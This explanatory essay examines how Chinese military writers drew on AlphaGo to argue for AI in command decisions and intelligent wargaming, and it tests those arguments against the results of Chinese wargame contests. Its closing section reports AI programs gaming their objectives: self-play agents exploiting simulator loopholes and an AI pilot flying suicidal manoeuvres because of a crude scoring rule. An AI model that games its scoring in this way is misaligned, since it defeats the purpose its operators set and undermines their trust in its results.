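# The AlphaGo-for-command argument in Chinese military writing on intelligent wargaming

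## What did AlphaGo do, and why did the Chinese military take notice?

The AlphaGo-for-command argument in Chinese military writing dates from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a computer program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, reasoned that planning a campaign is something like playing Go, so a machine that can beat the best players could also help commanders read a battle and choose a plan. Some expected such machines to surpass human commanders one day.

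In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can search every continuation. Until 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs. In October of that year AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, a result that specialists had thought was at least a decade away. It then played Lee Sedol of South Korea, a far stronger player, in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and won four games to one. In May 2017, at Wuzhen in eastern China, it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, three games to none. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Few people in China saw the match live. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military,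 reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that censors had forbidden websites to stream it.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that combines two main neural networks with a search procedure. The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability, in effect a shortlist of moves worth considering. The DeepMind team trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's next move 57 percent of the time. The value network takes a position and estimates, as a single number, who will win from there.

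The tree search, rather than either network, looks ahead by simulating many continuations from the current position. In each simulation, the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has already explored. It scores the position there with the value network and by playing the game out to the end with a fast, crude move-picker, then averages the two scores. It passes the result back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every move along the way.

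What decides which moves the search follows is a short formula. At each position the program takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the move in the simulations so far, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that grows with P and shrinks as the program visits the move more often.

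Suppose there are two candidate moves, A and B, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, A has 91 visits and an average value of 0.20, and B has 9 visits and an average value of 0.05. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The total for A is 0.20 + 0.7 × 10/92, or about 0.28, and the total for B is 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/10, or 0.35. B looks worse, but the next simulation goes to it because the program has hardly examined it. If that simulation scores −0.95, B's average falls to −0.05 and its total to about 0.22, and the search returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, here A.

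The formula also suggests how AlphaGo could lose. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol's 78th move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones, turned the game, and for more than ten moves afterwards AlphaGo still estimated that it was winning comfortably. In *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, Tian (2016) ran the position through the policy network of DarkForest, a rival program he had built at Facebook, and found the wedge ranked 31st among the candidate moves. A move with such a low P gets almost no bonus, and Tian thought AlphaGo had probably searched the replies to it too shallowly. He also suspected an error in the value network. Tian had no access to AlphaGo's code, but his diagnosis appeared in a Chinese automation journal in May 2016, so readers in China had a sober account of the program's weak points within two months of the match.

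### Self-play

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. The DeepMind team made a copy of the policy network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. The team then had it play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, to train the value network. They used separate games because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone, and an earlier version of the value network had memorized the results.

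Human games still mattered. During its search, AlphaGo used the policy network trained on expert games, because people consider a wider range of good moves than the copy trained through self-play did. Tian concluded that the program could not have existed without centuries of recorded play, and that a slightly larger board would require training on a large number of new games, whereas a professional would adapt after a few dozen.

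DeepMind removed half of that objection the following year. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and saw no human games. After about five million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a related Japanese game. The method still needed millions of games. A program can play that many only where a computer can referee them, and Go is ideal for this because both players see the whole board, a given move always has the same effect, one side's win is the other's loss, and the rules settle who has won.

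### Intelligentization and the command loop

AlphaGo fit a framework that PLA theorists already used, which divides military modernization into stages. During informatization, networks, sensors and precision weapons decide how well a force fights. In the next stage, intelligentization (智能化), AI becomes central to fighting power. In a longer study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Kania traces much of the PLA's urgency to its experience of informatization, when it fell behind the United States and spent years catching up. Its officers feared a second "generational gap". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

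Intelligentization covers drones, missiles, intelligence analysis and other areas. The AlphaGo-for-command argument is about one of them, the intelligentization of command decision-making, which means using AI to assess a situation, generate and compare plans, and support or make the decision.

The usual argument for using AI in command is speed. Military writers in China, as in the West, describe combat as a contest between two OODA loops, the American colonel John Boyd's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes its cycle faster leaves the other reacting to events that have already passed. According to a 2021 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, the cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and close to zero in the Nagorno-Karabakh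 war of 2020. The article concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone are now too slow. These figures are better evidence of what worries PLA writers than of a trend. They hardly measure the same thing, since a drone that finds and strikes a single target is not doing the work of a coalition headquarters.

If speed is the aim, the human can cause delay, and Chinese and American writers use the same three phrases for the human's role. With a person in the loop (人在回路中), someone must approve each action. With a person on the loop (人在回路上), the machine acts by itself while someone supervises and can step in. With people out of the loop, no one takes part in the individual decision, though someone chose to switch the system on. The phrases come from debates about weapons but also apply to command. A general who chooses among three plans offered by a staff program is in the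 loop, while a general who watches a screen as the program sends orders to units is on the loop.

### Wargames and a force without a war

The PLA has not fought a war since its 1979 conflict with Vietnam. In *Learning Without Fighting*, published in China Brief, Kania describes intense concern in China about "peace disease", the softening of a force that has only trained. Peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols teach little about fighting a major power. Because officers cannot learn command in battle, the PLA has relied in large part on computer wargames to teach it.

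In a computer wargame, players command simulated forces, and the software works out what each side can see, how units move and who survives an engagement. Hsieh (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術*, a Taiwanese study of technological competition between the United States and China, distinguishes two traditions of computer wargaming. The first grew out of board games and mainly trains people to make decisions. The second grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of military problems, and runs a scenario many times with random variation to compare plans and force mixes. AlphaGo had something to offer both, as an opponent for trainees and a way for analysts to search for plans. In *From Chess to Warfighting* (2021), Hsieh had also argued that AI must pass the test of wargames before it can contribute to real military decisions, because they are among the best available reproductions of combat.

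The PLA's wargaming programme was nearly twenty years old when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, describes its history in War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*. The first Chinese systems were clumsy and duplicated one another, and by the PLA's own account commanders distrusted them and units did not want to use them. In 1997 the military leadership reportedly ordered Hu Xiaofeng, a systems engineer who later became a major general, to the National Defense University in Beijing to take charge. His team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. The "Whetstone" series, from the early 2000s, trained commanders at the campaign level. "Absolute Victory" added politics and economics for strategic decisions, and in 2007 Hu began work on a system to link the campaign and strategic levels.

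Cheng's account of what these games were for explains much of the later interest in AlphaGo. The games were meant to teach officers to decide quickly with incomplete information and to change a plan when circumstances changed. They were also meant to produce results that did not depend on rank or a script. When one game produced a high casualty count, the organizers could show the players how the number was calculated. Officers trained this way had grown used to the idea that software could judge a command decision. In late 2016, Hu and Luo (2016) presented the method more broadly in *Wargaming*, as decision support for managing complex systems.

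A wargame also needs an enemy, and in PLA exercises the Blue Force (蓝军) plays that role, as a red team does in Western ones. Kania reports that Hu and other researchers wanted to build a Blue Force that ran on AI. AlphaGo's games were encouraging because some of its moves had startled professional players, and trainees learn more from an opponent that uses tactics they haven't thought of than from one that follows the manual. This was the start of intelligent wargaming (智能兵棋), in which AI programs play one or more sides or advise the human players. By September 2017 Chinese researchers were entering programs against human teams.

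PLA researchers knew that machine learning needs large amounts of data and that they had little from real operations, least of all about a likely opponent. Self-play particularly appealed to them because a program that generates its own experience seemed to get around this shortage. But that experience is only as accurate as the simulator, and the rules of a wargame are its designers' estimates of how weapons and people behave.

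Kania wrote that PLA thinking about AI had been shaped "not by a war but by a game". The seminars that followed the Lee Sedol match, including a 2016 workshop on AlphaGo and command, support her account of where the excitement came from, but the work itself began earlier. Chinese military researchers were applying expert systems, an early form of AI built from hand-written rules, to operations research in the late 1980s. At the National University of Defense Technology, Liu Zhong's team had been trying to automate parts of command since 2006 and had reportedly supplied a new system to some units by December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played in Seoul. PLA researchers had also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s meant to predict how a battle would develop and propose courses of action. AlphaGo gave these researchers a public success to cite, in a game that China regards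 as its own.

In July 2017, two months after the Ke Jie match, China's State Council issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment" and other applications. "Military deduction" (军事推演) is the Chinese term for wargaming, simulation and related planning. The passage is one sentence in a document that also covers farms, courts and elderly care, and it sets no military targets. That October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should speed up intelligentization. Building intelligent wargames has since become ordinary engineering. In November 2025 the China Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued a technical standard for the people who build them, CICC's *Requirements for the design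 of an intelligent wargame system* (2025).

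## What do Chinese military writers conclude from AlphaGo?

PLA writers began drawing lessons from AlphaGo within days of the Seoul match and kept returning to it through 2017, in journals, lectures and PLA Daily. Nearly all of them wanted machines to help commanders. Few said plainly whether a machine could do a commander's work better than a person, or whether it should ever do that work alone. Put together from several writers, the argument runs as follows:

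1. Commanding a campaign is like playing Go.
2. AlphaGo beat the best Go players by judging whole positions, and it found moves that no human expected.
3. A commander's decisions call for judgement of the same kind.
4. Combat is becoming too fast for human minds to follow.
5. So machines should help commanders decide, and may one day surpass them.

The comparison with Go gives a reason to think that a machine could make command decisions well. It does not support the separate claim that machines are needed for their speed. Each player in Seoul had two hours of main thinking time, and AlphaGo won because its moves were better, regardless of how quickly it played them. A reader can therefore accept either claim without the other, as some PLA writers later did.

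English-language readers know most of the early articles through Kania, whose *Battlefield Singularity* cites them in its notes. She often gives a writer's conclusion in a sentence and leaves out the reasoning. She does this with the 2016 workshop summary; the articles by Chen Hanghui, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, Yuan Yi, and Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao; Hu Xiaofeng's lecture on Deep Green; and the sceptical essay by Li Renbo and Huang Jin. It is therefore clearer what these writers concluded than how they would have answered an objection.

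### From the board to the battlefield

Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao made the comparison most directly in "Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Commanders?", published in PLA Daily on 8 June 2017, less than two weeks after the Ke Jie match. In Kania's translation, "the board may be likened to the battlefield", the game to the art of war, and the player to a commander planning strategy. The argument depends on the assumption that what makes someone good at Go also makes them good at war, and matching the parts of a game to the parts of a war does not show this.

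Military researchers had linked the match to command much earlier. On 2 April 2016, eighteen days after the last game in Seoul, the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and "the Intelligentization of Military Command and Decision-Making". The participants came from three institutions: the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission, China's top military body; the National Defense University, which educates senior officers; and the National University of Defense Technology, where Liu Zhong's team was building command software.

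*The inscrutability of artificial intelligence in go… and nuclear warfare* (American Go E-Journal, 2019) gives an indirect account of what the workshop concluded. It quotes The Economist, which quoted a single source. According to that source, the lesson was that a machine could devise better "tactics and stratagems" than a person in a game that resembles a wargame. If the wording is faithful, the participants' claim was about wargames and did not extend to war itself. But the account dates from three years after the workshop, and a one-sentence conclusion could easily leave out disagreement among the participants.

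Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, went further in "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?", an article published in January 2017, between the two matches. According to Kania, the article presents AlphaGo as a turning point which showed that AI could handle analysis and strategizing as complex as war requires, and that it might have an advantage that the human mind cannot match.

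Strong Go players often explain a move by intuition, and officers speak of an "art of command" that needs creativity. AlphaGo had played moves that experts called creative and could not at first explain. To someone who thought of command as an art, a machine seemed to have acquired the quality that was supposed to keep commanders safe from automation. But AlphaGo had shown creativity within one set of fixed rules, and these writers needed to argue that a commander's creativity is the same thing.

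Some officers also expected war to become more like Go. In March 2017 Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming wrote that big data, cloud computing and networked sensors would make command more "scientific", help to overcome the fog of war and make the battlefield more transparent. His argument did not depend on AlphaGo, but it suggests how a PLA reader could accept that a battlefield is less transparent than a Go board and still find the comparison useful as a description of where war was heading.

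### The battlefield singularity

Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" on 18 March 2016, three days after the Seoul match ended. The article is the source of one of the most quoted ideas in this literature, the battlefield singularity (奇点), which is the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow.

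As Kania summarizes the argument, AI and closer integration of people with machines let an army decide faster and so act first, which raises the pace of operations. Eventually a commander can no longer take part in each decision and moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop," keeping the final authority while machines handle the individual choices. The army reorganizes so that intelligent machines do most of the fighting and people remain as planners, administrators and commanders.

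Even Chen, who predicted the singularity, left humans in command, though without a part in each decision. Giving up that part is still a large concession, since a commander who cannot follow the fighting will struggle to know when to step in.

Others argued from speed more cautiously. Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote about the challenges of intelligentization for military command in China Military Science in July 2016. Kania cites them on the point that thinking speed was becoming more important, which could lead to greater reliance on AI. A year later, a Chinese defence industry expert told People's Daily Online that warfare had entered an era of "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather and analyse information and make the decision cycle "flexible and automatic". The expert said that an "OODA 3.0" centred on AI was still to come.

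Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu made the case for speed in PLA Daily (2021) without mentioning AlphaGo. They traced the shrinking OODA loop from the Gulf War to Nagorno-Karabakh and wrote that a joint force's "window of advantage" was becoming harder to catch. They expected commanders to make decisions amid fierce opposition, a complex environment and rapid change. Unlike Go players, the commanders they described would also face incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries and unclear rules of engagement.

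Speed matters most when a missile is minutes away, and air and missile defence systems in several countries are already highly automated. AlphaGo's success is more relevant to decisions such as where to land an army, for which a staff usually has days and needs a good plan. A writer who conflates these two kinds of decision can make it seem that machines must take over campaign planning because drones strike quickly.

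### Assist, outperform or replace

The argument can lead to three conclusions. The weakest is that machines should assist commanders. This requires only that their advice is often useful and that a commander can tell when it is not. A stronger conclusion is that machines will outperform people at some command tasks, such as comparing plans or playing the enemy in an exercise. Supporting it requires testing machines against people at those tasks. The strongest conclusion is that machines should replace commanders. This would require machines to cope with situations nobody had planned for, and would leave open who is responsible for the result.

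The weakest conclusion appears in the most official text, an article that the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission published in August 2016 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article discussed remarks that Xi Jinping had made while inspecting the joint operations command centre. According to Kania, the department cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. The department wanted a better joint command system, and AlphaGo was a convenient argument for building one. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the science and technology chief who had warned the PLA about being disrupted, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a human-machine hybrid.

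The workshop participants, if The Economist's source reported them correctly, thought machines could outperform people in something like a wargame. Yuan Yi held a broader version of this view. On 15 June 2017, a week after Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao's article, PLA Daily published another, "Actual Combat Training Should Leverage Artificial Intelligence". It was one of several commentaries after the Ke Jie match that proposed using AI to make exercises harder, more complex and more efficient. This proposal is easier to defend than most, because an AI opponent can be useful in training even if it doesn't represent war accurately.

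No writer whom Kania names in this debate plainly advocates replacing commanders. Yuan Yi raises the idea in a title phrased as a question, as do Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao. Kania's own summary says that AI might support "and perhaps even eventually supplant" human decision-making on the battlefield. She also cautioned, based partly on conversations with PLA academics, that the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in warfare. The bolder predictions came from individual researchers and instructors, who could speculate more freely than a staff department.

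### Deep Green and the engineers

Chinese engineers already had Deep Green in mind when they came to AlphaGo. Deep Green was a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander would sketch options for both sides, and software would fill in the details. A simulator would then play the options against one another and arrange the outcomes as a tree of possible futures. As reports arrived from the battle, the program would discard branches that had become unlikely and prompt for new options to suit where the battle seemed to be heading. The aim, in a phrase Kania quotes, was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle".

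Researchers in China had published reviews of Deep Green's technology by 2013, three years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng, the major general who led the PLA's wargaming programme, wrote about Deep Green with Rong Ming in the Journal of Command and Control. Hu had spent about three years in the late 1980s as a visiting AI researcher at the University of California. On 13 July 2016 he gave a lecture called "The Challenge of the Intelligentization of Command Information Systems", which examined Deep Green at length. Later that year Jin Xin published an article in the same journal that drew lessons for command and control from both Deep Green and AlphaGo.

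Deep Green and AlphaGo both look ahead by building a tree of possible futures, which quickly becomes too large to explore in full. Deep Green relied on a commander to suggest which options to explore, while AlphaGo's policy network had learned to select them itself. An engineer who had spent years on Deep Green could reasonably see AlphaGo as the missing part, although it would have to relearn this from simulated or real battles instead of games of Go.

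This version of the argument requires only a simulator good enough to learn from and a measure of which outcomes are better, so it can hold even if war isn't like Go in any deep sense. Its most natural application is a tool for the staff. Kania describes Hu's work after the match as research on simulating intelligentized warfare and on intelligent assistance to commanders. She also reports that PLA analysts saw in AlphaGo a way to model operations, project their course and improve a plan before carrying it out.

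Civilian researchers could be bolder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Where does AlphaGo go*, proposed an "AlphaGo Thesis". The name recalls the Church–Turing thesis, a founding idea of computer science, which holds that a simple idealized machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. The paper came mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences but also listed a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, so the ambition was not confined to civilian research.

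### Objections from inside the PLA

The PLA's sceptics seldom opposed military AI as such. In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" on the PLA's news website. According to Kania, they warned that AI is not "all powerful" and advised starting from actual military requirements and setting priorities. Two months earlier Li had co-written an article proposing AI for small, scattered units, where it might help with missions and even with ideological work and psychological counselling. Li objected only to indiscriminate enthusiasm. AlphaGo had encouraged much of that enthusiasm, but success at one task is a poor guide to which other tasks deserve funding.

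Zhu Qichao, who directed a centre for strategic studies at the National University of Defense Technology, raised a more basic objection. Zhu (2017), in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, began with the Ke Jie match and accepted that AI would make war faster and more precise, but argued that it "may never replace human ingenuity" because human ingenuity had created it. This argument is weak, since people have often built machines that outdo them, and AlphaGo's surprising moves were obvious evidence against it.

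Zhu's practical objections in the same article are better. An enemy could damage an AI system with malware, and an uncontrollable system could kill innocent people. When a mission goes wrong, Zhu pointed out, the blame might fall on the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander, and mixing human and machine control makes blame harder to assign. Zhu wanted an international law on AI weapons. The article appeared in English in China Daily, a state newspaper with a large foreign readership, so it is better evidence of what a PLA scholar was willing to tell foreigners than of how officers argued among themselves.

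In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) raised similar doubts in Chinese, warning about the speed claimed for AI. The writer imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI systems, as soon as war began, picked out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and designed rapid strikes against them. The other side would have less time to respond, so each side would be more tempted to strike first. If machines were also making strategic decisions, a misjudgement could be ruinous. The writer expected states to press on anyway, even with unreliable systems, because none would risk falling behind. The writer called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

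This PLA Daily article is the most serious reply in the PLA's press to the singularity argument, because the contributor accepts nearly all of Chen Hanghui's description. Both writers expected that machines would shorten the time for decisions and that human supervision would fade. Chen described an army reorganized to fight that way, but the contributor thought the same process could start a war that neither side wanted.

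A single article could also contain both enthusiasm and doubt. Li Shihua and his co-authors argued in 2021 that decisions based on experience were too slow, but they ended their article by warning about the "black boxes" of machine learning. They wrote that people cannot reliably predict or explain what such systems have learned, and that the potential risk grows as machines become more autonomous. On the same page of PLA Daily, Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping recommended AI as an "external brain" for strategic wargames. They expected it to strengthen the Blue Force and to identify, from many runs of a game, the factors that decided the outcome. They also expected human decision-makers to still give the exercise its "soul" and people to lead the evaluation.

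By 2022 this division of labour had become a formula. In a PLA Daily essay that June, Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian wrote that the human brain alone could hardly keep up with modern war, and that decisions based on data would replace those based on intuition and experience. Their rule was that humans lead and machines assist, with humans using their judgement to intervene at critical moments. Like Li Shihua and his co-authors, they did not use AlphaGo to support their argument. They worried about bad data, the machine's hidden reasoning and misunderstandings between people and machines. They also looked forward to a shift from "assisted decision-making" to "intelligent decision-making", but never explained how much of the decision humans would still make afterwards.

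The insistence on human leadership dates back to at least November 2017, when Zhang Fengpo published an article titled "Military intelligence must highlight the human role", which Hsieh Yu-lin cites in a Taiwanese air force journal in 2020. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) later brought the idea to the ranks. It appeared in a People's Navy series meant to help Chinese naval personnel understand intelligent warfare and Xi Jinping's call for faster development of unmanned combat forces.

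## Does winning at Go or at wargames show that a machine can command?

AlphaGo showed that a machine can beat the best human players at Go. The argument that a machine can also command depends on two more claims. The first is that a method that wins at Go can also win at wargames, and the second is that a program that wins at wargames would be of some use in a war. Chinese engineers have been testing the first claim since 2017 by setting programs against people in wargames. These matches can't test the second claim, so anyone who accepts it has to argue that wargames are enough like war.

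### From Go to wargames

AlphaGo's method depended on the features that make Go ideal for self-play. The table compares Go on those features with computer wargames, war, and StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time.

| | Go | StarCraft II | Computer wargame | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Players see everything | Players see what their units see | Players see what their units see | Reports are partial, late and sometimes false |
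| Rules | Fixed | Fixed between updates | Designers revise them as weapons and tactics change | No complete rulebook |
| Simulator | Exact | Exact | Exact for the game, approximate for the war | Approximate at best |
| Result | Count of the board | One side destroyed or resigns | Points chosen by the designers | Political aims, which can change |
| Practice | Millions of games | Millions of games | As many games as the computers can run | Each war happens once |

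Hsieh points out that a wargame can have a hundred or more kinds of piece, while each Go player has one, and that both sides in a wargame can act at the same time.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which built the wargaming program Prophet, offers a more technical comparison. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked five kinds of game for six features that make decisions hard for a program. Go had two: long sequences of decisions, and strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. StarCraft also had hidden information and units that must cooperate. Only wargames had all six, adding unequal sides and the combination of heavy chance with permanent losses.

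Self-play is harder when the two sides are unequal. AlphaGo could learn by playing both colours because the task was nearly the same for each. In some wargame scenarios, Red has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, including drones that circle until they find a target, while Blue has more tanks. The two sides therefore need different skills, and if the stronger side wins almost every game, the weaker one has few successes to learn from.

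Chance affects every attack. The software works out how strong an attack is, adjusts for conditions, looks up a result using a roll of two dice, and adjusts again, so the same attack can destroy a squad or do nothing. Unlike a StarCraft player, a wargamer can't build replacements, and among experts the loss of a unit often decides the game. This makes it harder to learn which plans are good. If one plan wins 55 percent of the time and another 50 percent, it takes about 800 runs of each before the gap is twice the statistical error.

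When the journal accepted their review in September 2021, Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved either problem for wargames. Researchers had tried learning methods on small, symmetrical cases such as a fight between matched tanks. Most programs in Chinese competitions were still hand-written, with programmers turning the habits of expert players into decision rules. A win by such a program owes little to AlphaGo's method. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so the review is a better guide to the contests of 2017 and 2018 than to what a program could do now.

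### What StarCraft changed

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank in StarCraft II, above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. According to Hsieh, it first learned from recordings of human games until it could beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 95 percent of the time, and then it played against itself.

DeepMind had to modify self-play to make it work for AlphaStar. A program that trains only against its latest version may learn to beat paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and forget how to beat paper. DeepMind therefore kept older versions as opponents so that AlphaStar had to keep beating them.

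The result answered one serious objection to the argument from Go by showing that a program could play very well without seeing everything, while directing many units through thousands of decisions in real time. But StarCraft differs from Go mainly in the first row of the table above. Like Go, it has an exact simulator, a clear winner and as many practice games as DeepMind could pay for. Its designers also balance the sides to keep matches fair, whereas no enemy in war will do so. Hsieh adds that AlphaStar had not yet played the best human players.

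Hsieh also wrote that AlphaGo's combination of policy network, value network and tree search had carried over to StarCraft. That overstates how much carried over, because AlphaStar did not search ahead through a tree of moves. Self-play did carry over, and it required a lot of computing power. Yin and colleagues put AlphaStar's training hardware at 50,400 ordinary processors plus more than 200 of Google's AI processors.

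### The contests

Chinese programs began playing wargames against people in public about a year and a half after the match in Seoul. Kania collected the early results in China Brief. The last column of the table gives the chance that a side no better than its opponent would do at least as well by luck, assuming each point in the score represents one game.

| Date | Program | Human opponents | Score | Chance by luck |
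|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Prophet 1.0 | Several teams | 7–1 | 3.5% |
| December 2017 | Prophet 1.0 | "Top teams" | 3–1 | 31% |
| April 2018 | Xiao Yi | Players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University | 6–2 | 14% |

If two players are evenly matched, eight games can turn out in 256 equally likely ways. In nine of those ways, a given side wins at least seven games, and in 37 it wins at least six. Prophet's first result is therefore fairly good evidence that it was the better player that day, while Xiao Yi's is weak evidence. Prophet won ten of 12 games across its two matches, which an equal player would manage about 2 percent of the time. Still, eight games give little indication of how much better a program is, since a 7–1 score is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 47 percent to over 99 percent.

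All of this assumes that the scores count games, but Kania does not say whether they count games, rounds within a game or teams beaten. If they count rounds, the percentages in the table mean very little, because a side that loses half its tanks in one round is likely to lose the next too. Repeated games against the same team are not fully independent either, since people learn an opponent's habits.

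AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol would fail this test, because an equally strong player would win at least four games out of five 19 percent of the time. It convinced people because everyone knew how strong Lee was, and because an improved version soon won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. The Chinese contests lacked an opponent of known strength. For example, *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (Chang 2026), an article by a retired Taiwanese colonel, describes Prophet's opponents in 2017 as a team of senior staff officers. But the news report it cites was about the finals of China's first national wargaming competition, which Hsieh describes as a contest for university students, especially those at military colleges.

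Little is also reported about the rules. Prophet played its September games without human help, and the early scenarios were apparently simple land battles, since Kania mentions plans to move on to sea, air and cyber ones. The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket developer, organized Xiao Yi's match on a platform used to train programs to make decisions about aerospace systems. Kania gives no time limits for either program's matches. Time limits matter because a computer can give orders to many units at once, much faster than a person clicking on each one.

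Later events were bigger but did not settle the question. In the "Prophet and Battle Sage" competition of September to December 2018, universities, institutes and companies entered programs against people and one another, but Kania reports no scores. Clay (2020), in *The PLA's AI Competitions*, thought that contests run by the PLA's equipment departments were important because they brought new people and ideas into a closed system of military research and procurement, and made the PLA more attractive to young engineers. These benefits do not depend on whether the winning program is any good at war.

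In 2020 AlphaWar, another program from the Institute of Automation, reportedly passed a Turing test: people who played with or against it could not tell that it was a machine. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, reported that some of them had played many rounds. AlphaWar still trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. Passing for human is also an odd goal for a successor to AlphaGo, which impressed PLA writers by finding moves that no human would have played.

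The National University of Defense Technology has its own program, Zhanlu ("Battle Skull"). Chang describes a naval scenario from the 2020 national competition in which Zhanlu's second version faced a massed air attack. Without human orders, it divided the air defence between its ships and its remaining aircraft and used decoys to make the attackers waste missiles. He concludes that the program can manage a whole mission, but one scenario is limited evidence for that. He also writes that Zhanlu took part in the large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, but he cites an opinion article for this.

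### From wargames to war

In December 2025 CCTV, China's state broadcaster, called the wargame the most realistic tool for simulating war and repeated a nickname for it, "the 0.999th war". Nobody has measured the gap between wargames and real war that the number implies.

Hu Xiaofeng, who led the PLA's wargaming programme, published an article on AlphaGo and wargaming with two co-authors in 2017. According to a summary by Yin and colleagues, Hu thought AlphaGo's techniques offered new opportunities but considered imitating intelligent human behaviour the hard part of wargaming. A program would have to understand the battlefield situation before it could decide what to do. AlphaGo did not face that problem in the same form, because it was given the complete and correct position on the board.

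A program trained by self-play learns whatever wins in its simulator, including tactics that work only because the simulator is wrong. If the designers forget to make tanks sink in marshes, the program may learn to attack across a marsh. Human players often ignore such a loophole because they know real tanks would sink. A program that has played a million games will probably find the loophole, and the better the program is at winning, the more likely it is to depend on it. Chang warns that the PLA's lack of recent combat could lead to its programs being fitted to imaginary battlefields in this way.

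A wargame's rules can also assume the result that someone hopes to get from it. Hsieh describes a tabletop game at RAND, an American research organization, in which the designers wrote the advantages of AI into the rules. One side could operate only four of its 12 robotic combat vehicles at a time without AI but all 12 with it, and AI also made the vehicles shoot faster and more accurately. Such a game can show how useful a capable AI would be, but not that anyone can build one.

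Scoring is another problem. In trials for an American programme on air combat, Hsieh reports, an AI pilot with a 51 percent chance of winning would try plainly suicidal manoeuvres, and sometimes it crashed or rammed its opponent. A simple scoring rule can produce this behaviour. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and breaking off as 0. Attacking with a 51 percent chance of winning then has an expected score of 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02, which is better than breaking off. If a loss counts as −2, because the aircraft and its pilot are hard to replace, the expected score of the same attack is −0.47. The pilot's skill is the same in both cases. Someone has to choose these values, and in war the choice is partly political. A government may want a town held until peace talks end, and then not want it at all. A commander is expected to notice this change, but a program with a fixed score will keep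 fighting for the town.

The enemy will also study the program and may try to deceive it. Lee Sedol could surprise AlphaGo, but he could not give it false information about the board. Chang thinks Taiwan's navy should give Chinese systems false heat, sound and radio signals so that they misjudge where its ships are. He proposes this because he believes Prophet can estimate the positions of hidden units from incomplete data, but he supports that claim with little more than the 2017 contest. If he is right about Prophet, his proposal is sensible and would change the data the program relies on.

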